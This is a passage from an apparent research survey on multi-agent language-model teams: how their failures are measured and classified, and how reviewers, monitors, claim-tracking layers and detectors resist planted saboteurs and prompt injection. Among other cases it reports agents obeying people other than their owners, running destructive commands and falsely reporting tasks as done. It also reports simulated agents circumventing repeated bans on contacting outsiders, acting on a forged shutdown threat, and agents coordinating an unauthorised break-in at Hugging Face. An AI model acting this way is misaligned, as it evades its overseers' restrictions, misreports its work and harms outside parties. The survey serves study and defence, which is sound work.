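The failure ratios in the table are what Kim and colleagues call task-level error amplification. They put it at about 1.1 to 1.3 for teams. Their overall success rates give 1.18 for independent teams, which failed on 63.0% of tasks against the single agent's 53.4%, and 1.01 for centralized teams, which failed on 53.7%. (These overall rates seem to come from only the first four benchmarks. Averages over all six give 1.14 and 1.03.)

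The trace-level factor, an estimate from the logs of the extra work caused by poor coordination, is much larger, at 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized.

The two measures can differ this much because a task can fail only once, however many errors its log contains. If the shop's coder copies a wrong delivery charge into ten files, the log contains ten errors, but they can cause only one failed task. If the tester then corrects all ten, the log still contains them but the task succeeds. The task-level factor also cannot exceed 1 / 0.534, or 1.87, because the single agent fails on 53.4% of tasks and a team can fail on at most 100%.

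It is less clear what the 17.2 counts. It cannot be total work, because independent teams took only 58% more turns than the single agent. It is also odd as a measure of coordination failures, since independent agents never exchange messages, and Kim and colleagues' own breakdown of errors lists no coordination failures for these teams:

| Error rate | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
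|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Calculation errors that build up | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Forgetting earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Coordination failures | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

In hybrid teams, coordination failures rose to 12.4%. The breakdown supports the idea that checking reduces errors, but by much less than might be expected from the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4. On average, the three designs with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than the single agent, and independent teams made 4.6% more. The trace-level factor is best read as a rough ranking of the designs.

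Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts a configuration's success rate. The trace-level factor predicted success only in combination with the single agent's score, not by itself or in combination with the number of tools. Designs with high amplification lost more on tasks that a single agent does well. But the factor has just one value per design, as do overhead and the other measures of coordination. With five designs, a regression can hardly separate the effects of these measures.

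The full model explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fit. A simpler version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the measures of coordination add little. However, the full model picked the best design for 87% of the left-out configurations, compared with 54% for a choice based on ability alone and 20% for a random choice. These configurations came from the same benchmarks as those used in the fit, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that success rates on an unfamiliar benchmark are hard to predict.

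The single agent's score was the most reliable predictor of whether adding agents would help. When it exceeded about 45%, adding agents usually made results worse. This rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work.

### Weak managers and weak workers

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models from the same developer on the web research tasks. In centralized teams, strong workers under a weak manager did better than weak workers under a strong manager, for all three developers. With Anthropic's models, a weak manager with strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% for a team of only strong models. With at most 100 tasks, a gap of this size could be due to chance.

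This seems to contradict the planted-fault experiments, in which a faulty manager did more harm than a faulty worker, but the faults were different. A weak manager may give vague instructions that a capable worker can interpret sensibly, whereas a saboteur's instructions are clear and wrong. A developer with only one strong model may therefore get more from it as a worker, but protection against deliberate errors should still start with the manager.

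### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified failures from logs, because success rates do not show what went wrong in a particular run. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version in which expert annotators examined five open-source frameworks on 150 tasks. The collection has since grown to 1,642 logs from seven frameworks, including AutoGen, ChatDev and CrewAI, and according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model assigned the labels.

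The classification has 14 failure modes in three categories. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) defines the categories, and *LumiMAS* (2025) explains several of the modes. The examples from the shop's team are invented:

| Category | Failure modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | The coder charges for delivery on every order, although the specification exempts large ones |
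| Misalignment between agents | restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | The planner knows that the shop counts discounts first but does not tell the coder |
| Verification | stopping too early; checking too little; checking wrongly | The tester tries orders of 20 and 80 euros, but not 50, and approves the program |

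Annotators applied the classification consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. For example, if two annotators agree on 94% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (94 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.88. Annotators who agree this closely recognise the same events in a log, but they could all be wrong about whether an event caused the failure.

Later papers use the classification less consistently. *LumiMAS* uses mode 2.4 for withholding information, while *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for agents that interpret the same target differently. Anyone combining counts from several papers should check the definitions as well as the mode numbers.

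A category's share of the labels is also a poor guide to how many failures a developer could prevent by fixing it. Suppose the shop's planner writes an ambiguous rule, the coder does not ask about it and the tester approves the wrong program. The run could receive one label from each of the three categories, but a clearer rule, a question from the coder or a better test could each have prevented the failure. If every failure were like this, each category would have a third of the labels, but fixing any one category would prevent all the failures.

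### Weak checking in failed and successful runs

Logs of successful runs help to show which events matter. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the 14 modes to agents that diagnose problems, and compared failed with successful runs. Wrong verification, in which an agent approves faulty output, had the largest gap of any mode:

| Model | Failed runs with wrong verification | Successful runs with wrong verification |
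|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of the gap follows from the definition, because a run that ends with an approved wrong answer contains a wrong approval. More surprisingly, half of the successful runs with GPT-OSS-120B also contained one. If half of all runs failed, a run with a wrong approval would have a 65% chance of failure with GPT-OSS-120B and an 83% chance with Gemini-3-Flash. In a collection that contained only failures, wrong approvals with GPT-OSS-120B would seem to lead to failure almost every time.

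How a team coordinates seems to affect how it fails. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes three failures among agents that made forecasts. Where agents criticised each other's forecasts, a correct minority view disappeared. Where they worked in sequence, the later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the team still gave a confident probability. Where they had to reach a consensus, they settled near the midpoint. The paper concludes that a team's typical failure may be predictable from its design, although these examples cover only one case per design.

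Most of the logs behind the 14 modes come from teams that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three modes do not arise there: losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps. Other failures occur only when agents have separate clients. The classification would also count withheld information as a failure, even when the shop's agent is negotiating with a courier's agent and rightly withholds the highest price the shop would pay.

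Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove all of these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes them on this point in support of redundant agents. Cemri and colleagues also tried clearer roles and different ways of organising the work, and found neither sufficient. Newer results suggest that better models do help. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Gemini-3-Flash had fewer failures than the other two models and diagnosed problems more accurately.

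### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

To repair a team, a developer has to know where the error started. Suppose the planner writes "free above 50", the coder implements it and the tester approves it. The planner made the original mistake, the coder wrote the faulty line, and the tester had the last chance to stop it. Any measure of how accurately a method identifies the agent responsible therefore depends on a rule for choosing among the three.

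In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) attributed each failure to the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. People marked the responsible agent and step in failure logs from 127 systems, and the researchers tested whether language models could identify the same ones. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2%. The models tested are now old, so these figures are a historical baseline. They measure agreement with human annotators, who had to judge from a log what would have happened if one step had been different.

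The direct way to test such a judgement is to correct the step and rerun the rest of the task several times. If the shop's team succeeds in 3 of 10 unchanged reruns and in 8 of 10 after the planner's rule is corrected, the correction probably made a difference. But correcting the tester's decision might also lead to 8 successes in 10. Under the earliest-step rule, the planner would then be at fault, although a better tester might prevent more failures because it would also catch the coder's mistakes.

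Finding the faulty agent is easier than finding the faulty step because there are fewer agents than steps. A random guess picks the right agent a third of the time in a team of three, but the right step 2% of the time in a log of 50. Knowing the agent may be enough for a monitor that acts on suspected agents, but rewriting the faulty instruction requires knowing the step.

### Two weeks with agents that people tried to break

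Live systems add tools, long memories and contact with outsiders. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents ran in a laboratory for two weeks with access to email, the chat service Discord, stored files and the ability to run commands. Each agent had an owner and its own virtual machine. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, often trying to make them fail. The errors were therefore unplanned but not spontaneous, and the agents were not a team working on a shared task.

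The paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the system's state contradicted the report. Such a report is particularly harmful in a team, because a colleague without access to that system would have no reason to repeat the work.

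Contact between agents also helped to stop errors. The project's website (Bau Lab, 2026) describes two agents, Doug and Mira, that correctly rejected a person posing as their owner, although their check was circular and could have failed against a better impostor. In another case, Doug noticed a pattern of manipulation and warned Mira, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy without being told to. Links between agents can therefore spread warnings as well as errors, as Shen and colleagues found when they compared dense and sparse networks.

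The paper sometimes calls cases like these failed experiments because the attack did not go as planned. Bau Lab objects that the agents did the right thing. The disagreement matters to anyone who collects failures, because a successful defence can look like an experiment with nothing to report.

### Eight simulated towns over 16 days

Emergence AI, a start-up, ran a longer test in simulated towns and published it in September 2026 as Emergence World 2. The fullest account is in Inc. Russia, a business magazine. There were eight towns with ten agents each. Seven towns each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth mixed several. The agents earned a digital currency, built tools, remembered past events and could change their town's constitution if 70% of its living agents agreed.

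Most of the towns ran for 16 days, and the mixed town ran for 21. The town that used Grok 4.3 ended on its fourth day, when all its agents had run out of energy. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) counts seven towns instead of eight.

The first attack came in three waves between the fourth and seventh days. Agents received a link to a malicious page from an unknown sender, then a similar message that appeared to come from another resident, and finally a message with harmful instructions in its text. In all seven towns that faced the attack, agents recognised the danger and warned others. Some agents nevertheless went on using the harmful content, and some saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, an agent tried the malicious link again.

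Models of how errors spread usually count an agent as recovered once it stops repeating a false claim. That test can miss a problem like the stored link, which the agent could leave unused for almost two days and then use. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* points out that a check right after the attack could have suggested that the problem was over.

On the tenth day, every agent received a forged memo from the town's administrator. It claimed that humans were preparing a law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including the town. In every affected town, some agents acted on the claim or published it before checking it. After 78 minutes, the Gemini town passed a law to preserve its heritage. Over the next five days, it approved several constitutional amendments, including one that abolished its central bank.

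In the DeepSeek town, several agents checked the claim and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version continued to circulate. Claude agents took two days to publish a correction, and by then agents there had built other ideas around the supposed threat. Correcting the original claim does not automatically undo such ideas, or laws that the agents have already passed.

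Agents could also keep pursuing a shared goal despite attempts to remove it. Without being told to, the Claude agents decided to contact real people outside the simulation, divided up the work and received replies from four of them. They continued through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. When the researchers finally blocked all contact, the agents agreed on a vow of silence and exchanged about 81% fewer messages, although their instructions told them to continue working. The agents reached agreement easily, but what they agreed on interfered with their task.

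According to Techno-Science, none of the eight towns withstood all three kinds of attack, the third of which exposed agents' private memories. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the Grok town had ended before the forged memo appeared. The accounts agree that the environment was designed to bring out weaknesses, and each town ran only once. The study therefore shows that these failures can happen, but not how common they are or whether Claude agents generally correct a rumour more slowly than DeepSeek agents.

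The mixed town gives some reason to look at the group as well as the model. Agents built on some models committed dozens or even hundreds of harmful or unwanted acts a day among copies of themselves, but almost none among other models. *Emergence World* (2026), a paper on the same simulation platform, argues for assessing the agents, their environment and the feedback between them as a whole system. These results come from a single mixed town, so they cannot show which of its features made the difference.

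### How conduct spread in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

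The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, so by design they were close to an independent team, but the board gave them a communication network that the design did not include. Conclusions about chains, stars or complete networks apply only if the agents are linked as the developer intended, and a developer can check this only by watching what the agents send and read.

Some of the 700 agents may have joined without being persuaded by others. Agents that face the same task and run on similar models can arrive at the same idea separately, just as they can make the same mistakes in a vote. Measuring the board's effect would require knowing what each agent had read before it joined, or comparing the group with agents that had no board.

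About 500 agents did not take part, but they did not necessarily resist. Some may have read the plan and refused, while others may never have seen it or may have finished their work too early to join. Only refusals would be evidence that honest agents can withstand pressure from a majority. Even an agent that refused may have done nothing to stop the others, whereas Doug's warning to Mira changed what a second agent did.

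### Why a failure record seldom identifies a better design

Comparing how often different kinds of team fail requires the total number of runs as well as the number of failures. Suppose a developer collects 80 failures, 60 from linear teams and 20 from hierarchical ones. If there were 900 linear runs and 100 hierarchical ones, the linear teams had three times as many failures but a lower failure rate, 6.7% compared with 20%. This comparison is impossible with most public collections, because they rarely include a count of the runs that did not fail.

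Even accurate failure rates can mislead if developers choose a team design to suit the task. They may use hierarchical teams mainly for difficult work, which would raise those teams' failure rate regardless of how the hierarchy itself affected performance. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every design with the same tasks, models and tools.

A detailed log is limited in a different way, because it records only what the original team did. It may show that the shop's tester approved the wrong charge, but it can't show whether a second tester would have caught the error. A second tester on the same model might have approved the charge too, or rejected a correct program in another run. To find out, the developer would have to rerun the same tasks several times each with the second tester, and include tasks on which the original team had succeeded.

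Such reruns are possible for a programming task that takes a few minutes. They are much harder for a town that ran for 16 days and used a large share of the study's roughly 50 billion tokens, or for an incident that involved another company's systems. Developers can still make a later comparison easier by recording every message and each agent's instructions and memory, so they can restart the team from the step before the error and change one thing at a time.

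## Trials of reviewers, monitors and removal of faulty members

Trials of remedies compare teams on the same tasks with the same faults, with and without the remedy. Some remedies change the members' instructions or add an agent that corrects messages. Others block individual claims, and the most drastic replace a member or cut its links to other members.

Even without a remedy, honest members repair some of the damage. Huang and colleagues used AutoTransform to turn GPT-3.5 agents into saboteurs. A saboteur working alone solved 3.9% of the programming problems, while their six teams, each with one saboteur, solved 44.9% on average. The teams solved 64.7% without a fault, which leaves a gap of 19.8 percentage points for a remedy to close.

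### Challenger and Inspector

Huang and colleagues designed two remedies. Challenger adds a warning to every member's instructions that a "vicious agent" is taking part, and tells each member to check the message it has received for deliberate errors before doing its own work. Inspector is an extra agent that reads each new message along with the conversation so far, and rewrites the message if it finds deliberate errors. In the shop's team, Challenger would prompt the tester to question the coder's `total > 50`, while Inspector would change the line to `total >= 50` before the tester received it.

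The researchers tried both remedies on the linear system Self-collaboration and the flat system Camel, again with GPT-3.5. These are the percentages of programming problems solved, with the Camel scores as they appear in *The Resilience of Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), an earlier version of the paper:

| System and fault | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration, no fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
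| Self-collaboration, AutoTransform | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Self-collaboration, AutoInject | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| Camel, no fault | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| Camel, AutoTransform | 32.5 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.7 |
| Camel, AutoInject | 29.3 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

The recovered share for Self-collaboration with both remedies is:

```
AutoTransform:  (75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 31.7 / 32.9 = 96.4%
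AutoInject:     (73.8 − 40.9) / (76.2 − 40.9) = 32.9 / 35.3 = 93.2%
```

The same calculation for Camel gives only 54.5% and 58.7%. Huang and colleagues quote the best of the four results, "up to 96.4%", in the paper's abstract, and claim in its text that the remedies restore nearly all of the lost performance, which is not true of Camel. In their conference slides, they claim more modestly that the remedies "recover partial performance".

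Camel may have recovered less because it has only two agents, and the faulty one writes the program. The honest agent can object to a bug but must rely on the faulty agent to fix it. Self-collaboration has a separate tester and a tool that runs the code, so it has more ways to act on an objection.

Neither remedy was consistently better. Inspector helped more against AutoTransform in Self-collaboration and against AutoInject in Camel, while Challenger helped more in the other two cases. In runs without a fault, Challenger's warning was false but did little harm. Self-collaboration solved two or three fewer of the 164 problems, and Camel solved no fewer. By contrast, a similar warning seemed to make agreement harder in the number games of Berdoz and colleagues.

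### Planted errors and a model's own errors

The remedies did little about ordinary mistakes. In runs without a planted fault, Self-collaboration failed on 39 of the 164 problems without the remedies and on 38 with both. When the team included a saboteur, the same remedies reduced the number of failed problems by about 52.

A likely reason is that the reviewers ran on the same model as the agents they reviewed. GPT-3.5 has a fair chance of noticing a bug planted in the solution to a problem it can solve, but it may well accept a wrong program when it cannot solve the problem itself. The prompts may also have contributed, since they refer to *deliberate* errors and a reviewer could treat accidental ones as outside its task. Repeating the test with a prompt that asks for any error, and then with a reviewer on a different model, would show how much each explanation matters.

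Developers whose agents are honest but fallible should therefore expect much less than 96.4% from this kind of reviewer. Xie and colleagues, whose outdated notice had spread despite reviewers in the teams, also tested self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own output before sending it. It did little against false messages disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix, keeping about 6% of final results free of the false claim, compared with about 2% without any defence.

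### Tracking single claims through messages

Xie and colleagues' own remedy is a layer of software between the agents that checks every message before delivery. A message can contain nine true statements and one false one, so the layer first splits it into claims that someone could check separately. It then compares each claim with a "lineage graph", a record of earlier claims, their sources, and which claims support or contradict each other. There are three possible outcomes:

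- If the confirmed part of the record supports the claim, the layer lets it through and records it as confirmed.
- If the claim contradicts the confirmed part of the record, the layer holds the message and returns it to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
- If the record does neither, the claim is uncertain, and the next step depends on a setting that the developer chooses.

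In Speed, the setting that uses the fewest resources, the layer passes uncertain claims on with a warning label and does not treat them as confirmed. Balanced checks uncertain claims from influential agents, such as aggregators, and Strict checks every uncertain claim.

Suppose the record contains the shop's rule, "free from 50 euros", as a confirmed claim. The planner then writes, "Delivery is free above 50 euros, and the program must be in Python." The layer returns the message to the planner because its first claim contradicts the rule. If the planner repeats the error too many times, the layer removes that claim and delivers the rest, so the repeated error cannot stop the team's work.

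The experiments used GPT-4o-mini to split the messages and a small model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, to compare the claims. The researchers checked uncertain claims with GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base they had built.

### What the figure of 89% counts

Xie and colleagues report that the layer "prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs". They count an infection as prevented if the run's final result does not contain the planted false claim, even if the result is wrong for another reason. The 89% is the average for the Speed setting across three frameworks and three ways of inserting the claim. The Balanced setting averaged 93% and the Strict setting 94%. When the result also had to be usable, the three settings reached 88%, 91% and 93%.

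The averages include attacks that inserted the false claim without any disguise, and most of these failed even when there was no defence. The disguised attacks are a harder test. The table shows the average percentage of uninfected results for the two disguises:

| Framework | No layer | Speed | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (chain) | 5.6 | 92.5 | 94.2 | 97.5 |
| AutoGen (complete network) | 1.4 | 97.5 | 95.9 | 100 |
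| LangGraph (star) | 0.3 | 67.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |

Almost every disguised attack succeeded without the layer, so its effect is larger than the 89% alone indicates. But the layer is also less dependable than that figure implies, since Speed kept only 58.3% of results uninfected when the false claim was disguised as company policy in LangGraph.

The protection layer greatly increases token use and running time. Runs that ended safely used an average of 21,227 tokens and 150 seconds with Speed, and 57,610 tokens and 218 seconds with Strict. In a related test, runs without the layer used 7,365 tokens and 41 seconds. Compared with those runs, Speed used roughly three times as many tokens and Strict nearly eight times as many.

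Two rival defences used fewer resources but also stopped most of the useful work. AGrail, which checks whole messages, kept 79% of final results uninfected but produced a safe and usable result in only 11% of runs. For a guard that permits only approved handovers between agents, the figures were 76% and 16%. On AutoGen, the attack with an undisguised false claim hardly ever succeeded even without a defence. AGrail kept all the results uninfected there, so a developer who looked only at infection rates would have thought it worked perfectly, but it produced a safe and usable result in only 8% of runs.

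Xie and colleagues also switched off parts of the layer to find out which ones mattered:

| Version, in the Strict setting | Uninfected results | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without splitting messages into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| Without screening and checking | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Without blocking and returning messages | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No layer | 2.2% | 7,365 |

Detection alone achieved almost nothing, although it used nearly five times as many tokens as running without a layer. Recognising a false claim helps only if the claim is then blocked or corrected. *MAS-FIRE* (2026), another study that planted faults in teams, similarly reports that designs with a feedback loop neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse.

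The layer's main weakness is probably its supply of confirmed facts. The researchers built the knowledge base knowing which tasks the teams would face. A shop that orders a new program may have nothing to check a claim against except its own request, which may be ambiguous. A mistake in the confirmed record would also be hard to remove. If the layer wrongly confirmed "free above 50", it would then block any agent that stated the correct rule.

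### ARGUS and misinformation in divided tasks

ARGUS, which Li and colleagues proposed for the planner-led teams in their misinformation experiments, also corrects messages on their way between agents. It selects the links that seem most important to watch and places a correcting agent on them, rather than keeping a record of every claim. That agent tries to work out what a misleading message is meant to achieve, then rewrites the message. The method needs no training.

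Li and colleagues report that ARGUS reduced their measure of misinformation by about 28% and improved task success under attack by about 10%. Planted misinformation had lowered the average success rate from 87.5% to 67.7%. ARGUS recovered about half of this loss if the 10% means percentage points, or about a third if it means a relative improvement.

This does not prove that the lineage layer is the better remedy, because Li and colleagues counted tasks the team completed successfully, while Xie and colleagues counted results without one particular false claim. A team can easily avoid that claim and still fail its task. A fair comparison would test both remedies on the same teams and measure both outcomes.

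### Finding attackers in the message graph

Other remedies try to identify faulty agents rather than faulty statements. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) converts each agent's messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and adds these to a graph of who wrote to whom. A graph neural network, which combines information about each agent with information about its neighbours, is trained on labelled examples to recognise attackers. The system then cuts the links of agents that the network classifies as attackers.

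Cutting off an attacker does not correct the agents it has already misled. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes attackers from infected agents, which are honest agents that began with an acceptable answer and later gave the one the attacker wanted, and treats both. When the defence dealt only with attackers, the attack success rate after three rounds was 30 points higher for attacks through an agent's tools and 11 points higher for attacks through its memory.

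Their system, INFA-Guard, looks at an agent's latest reply, the change from its previous reply and its average reply so far. It then estimates two probabilities for each agent, one of being an attacker and one of being infected. Since an infected agent must have caught the error from somebody, training penalises the detector for reporting an infection with no suspicious neighbour:

```
penalty = P × (1 − A)² × (1 − I)²
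```

P is the agent's probability of being infected. A is the highest probability of being an attacker among its neighbours, and I is the highest probability of being infected among them. With P = 0.8, A = 0.1 and I = 0.2, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.81 × 0.64 = 0.41. If one neighbour is very likely an attacker, with A = 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.005.

The definition of infection may include some agents that no other agent persuaded. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o agents changed 24% of their correct answers to disputed questions when they reconsidered them alone. An agent that happened to switch to the attacker's answer this way would count as infected, and the detector might then wrongly flag a neighbour.

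Once INFA-Guard has identified the attackers and the infected agents, it replaces each attacker with a copy of the member that seems least likely to be an attacker. A language model removes the harmful content from the infected agents' replies. The links between agents stay in place, so honest agents can continue to influence infected ones.

Zhou and colleagues compared INFA-Guard with several other defences, including Challenger, Inspector and AgentSafe, which sorts the agents' data into security levels. They tested false instructions on three kinds of question, as well as attacks through tools and memory. The table gives the attack success rate after three rounds, in percent, so lower is better. The individual tests are for Qwen3-235B, a model from 2025, and the last column gives the average of the same five tests for the older GPT-4o-mini:

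| Defence | Commonsense | General knowledge | School mathematics | Tools | Memory | Average | GPT-4o-mini average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 58.3 | 11.0 | 14.3 | 44.0 | 41.4 | 44.8 |
| Challenger | 72.8 | 61.0 | 15.9 | 7.0 | 54.3 | 42.2 | 32.0 |
| Inspector | 76.3 | 50.7 | 16.1 | 4.7 | 34.0 | 36.4 | 21.7 |
| AgentSafe | 75.8 | 64.2 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 47.7 | 39.7 | 31.7 |
| G-Safeguard | 26.3 | 22.7 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 17.4 |
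| INFA-Guard | 13.4 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 10.6 |

INFA-Guard lowered the attack success rate by an average of 33 percentage points, which the paper gives as 33%. It prevented about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. G-Safeguard already achieved most of this reduction, and treating infected agents as well lowered the rate by about 6 points more.

Challenger and Inspector did far worse here than in Huang and colleagues' trial. On Qwen3-235B, Challenger made three of the five attacks more successful, and Inspector lowered average attack success by only 5 points. The tasks may be one reason, since a reviewer can work through a short program line by line but can only check a factual answer by recall. Zhou and colleagues were also testing these remedies as rivals to their own, so they had less reason to adjust the prompts to a new model.

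### Stopping an agent that seems unsure

Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, monitor how uncertain an agent is when it chooses its next action. They do this to catch "rogue" agents, which harm the team through error rather than sabotage. In one test, a detective game, the agents hold different clues about a culprit, and any agent can end the game with an accusation. An agent that accuses too early makes the whole team fail, even if another agent holds the missing clue.

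The monitor is a simple classifier that uses the probabilities the model assigns to its possible actions. If it predicts that the team is likely to fail, it clears the conversation and the agents restart their discussion. Teams with the monitor outperformed the same teams without it by up to 17.4% in the detective game, 20% in a simulation where agents share a limited resource, and 2.5% in programming.

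A false alarm does less harm here than with a detector that removes members, because the team loses time and has to exchange its clues again but keeps everyone who holds a clue. Uncertainty is a poor sign of sabotage, though, because a saboteur's answer is already decided. An honest agent that has adopted a false claim may show just as little uncertainty. The small gain in programming may also mean that many coding errors come from confident agents.

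### False alarms and unfamiliar faults

A detector that works well during an attack can still do more harm than good in ordinary use, where attackers are rare. Suppose it flags 90% of attackers and 10% of honest members, and one run in 100 contains an attacker. In 100 runs with teams of six, it would flag about one attacker and 60 honest members. The attack success rates in the table do not measure this harm, because every test included an attack. Developers would also need to test the same defences on teams with no faulty members. Huang and colleagues ran such tests on Challenger and Inspector, and the worst loss was 1.6 points.

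Zhou and colleagues' comparison shows that the benefit of removal can be uncertain. It tested two versions of AgentXposed, one that tries to redirect suspected agents and one that expels them. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded on average 40.0% of the time against the redirecting version and 40.2% against the expelling version, slightly below the 44.8% without a defence. In school mathematics, attacks succeeded more often when the system expelled suspects (35.7%) than when it had no defence (18.0%). Expelling honest agents by mistake could cause this, because it gives the attacker a larger share of the team.

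Removal also does more harm when members have different jobs or information. INFA-Guard replaces a removed agent with a copy of another agent, including its role, memory and tools. This does little harm when everyone answers the same question, but if the shop's coder were replaced by a copy of the tester, nobody would be left to write the program. Wolf and colleagues found that removing a known deceptive agent was worth losing its part of a text, but a detector cannot identify deceptive agents with certainty.

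A defence's effectiveness can depend heavily on the kind of attack. On Qwen3-235B, AgentSafe stopped nearly all attacks through tools, more than INFA-Guard did, but it barely lowered the success rate of attacks on commonsense questions and raised that of attacks on general knowledge. G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard learn from examples of planted attackers, which argue persistently for a falsehood. A weak coder that makes an unintentional boundary error in one task out of three does not behave this way, so a detector trained on attackers may well miss it. Training a detector on one type of fault and measuring its missed faults and false alarms on another would test this directly.

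### When the reviewer is faulty

A reviewer can also fail, and the harm it can do depends on its powers. Inspector can rewrite every message in the team. Huang and colleagues modelled it on AutoInject, so a faulty Inspector would in effect apply AutoInject to every member instead of just one. Challenger does not create this risk, because it spreads the checking across the team and lets no agent change another's messages.

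In a small additional experiment, Huang and colleagues made two members of AgentVerse faulty at once. The solver proposes answers, the critic reviews them and the planner directs the work. These are the percentages of 50 mathematics questions that the team answered correctly:

| Faulty members | AutoInject | AutoTransform |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 20 | 16 |
| Solver and critic | 14 | 14 |
| Solver and planner | 12 | 2 |

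With the faulty critic, the team answered three fewer questions correctly in one case and one fewer in the other, which could be chance. The faulty planner did more damage, especially when it sabotaged deliberately. The critic's errors may have mattered less because the solver already got most questions wrong, which left few correct answers to spoil. A test with a faulty critic and an honest solver would be more informative about reviewers.

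Developers can limit the risk by letting a reviewer object to a line but not rewrite it. If the shop's Inspector attached its comment to the coder's original line, the tester could compare the two. A faulty Inspector could still mislead the tester, but it couldn't hide what the coder had written. Keeping the original would also let developers measure how often the reviewer turns a correct line into a wrong one.

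### Running the code

Some checks do not need a language model's judgement. The external tool that runs Self-collaboration's programs made planted syntax errors almost harmless, even without Challenger or Inspector.

The tool did little against bugs, but the two remedies recovered most of the loss that bugs caused. The tool and the reviewers therefore complement each other. The tool catches every program that cannot run, however convincing the code looks. Reassuring comments misled all six of Huang and colleagues' systems, but they do not affect whether a program runs. A reviewer may notice that a program runs but does the wrong thing.

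Running a program on examples with known answers extends the external check to bugs. HumanEval's automatic tests work this way.

Someone still has to decide what the correct answers are. If the shop's tester takes them from the planner's faulty specification, the wrong program will pass, so it is safest to get a few examples of correct answers from the shop itself.

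## Trials of weighted voting and message filtering

A majority vote gives every member's answer the same weight, so three saboteurs in a team of five can outvote two honest members. A team could give more weight to answers more likely to be right, but it needs a way to identify them. Researchers have tried relying on an outside judge that tracks past work, the members' own confidence, a panel of evaluators, and separate ratings by each agent that receives a message. Most of these methods also give the team a fixed procedure for reaching a result. Berdoz and colleagues found that agents relying on discussion alone often fail to agree.

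### Credibility scores from past work

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a credibility score between 0 and 1, which starts at a default such as 0.5. After each question, an outside model (GPT-4o mini) judges the team's answer and sets a reward r between −1 and 1. It also reads the discussion and estimates each agent's contribution c to the answer. The published rule for updating the scores is:

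```
new score = old score × (1 + η × c × r)
```

The learning rate η controls how fast the scores change. When the agents do not talk to each other, the researchers calculate c without a judge, as a Shapley value. This is the average change in the reward when an agent's answer is added to each possible group of the others' answers. When the agents do talk, this calculation would require a separate discussion for every group, which would take too much computation.

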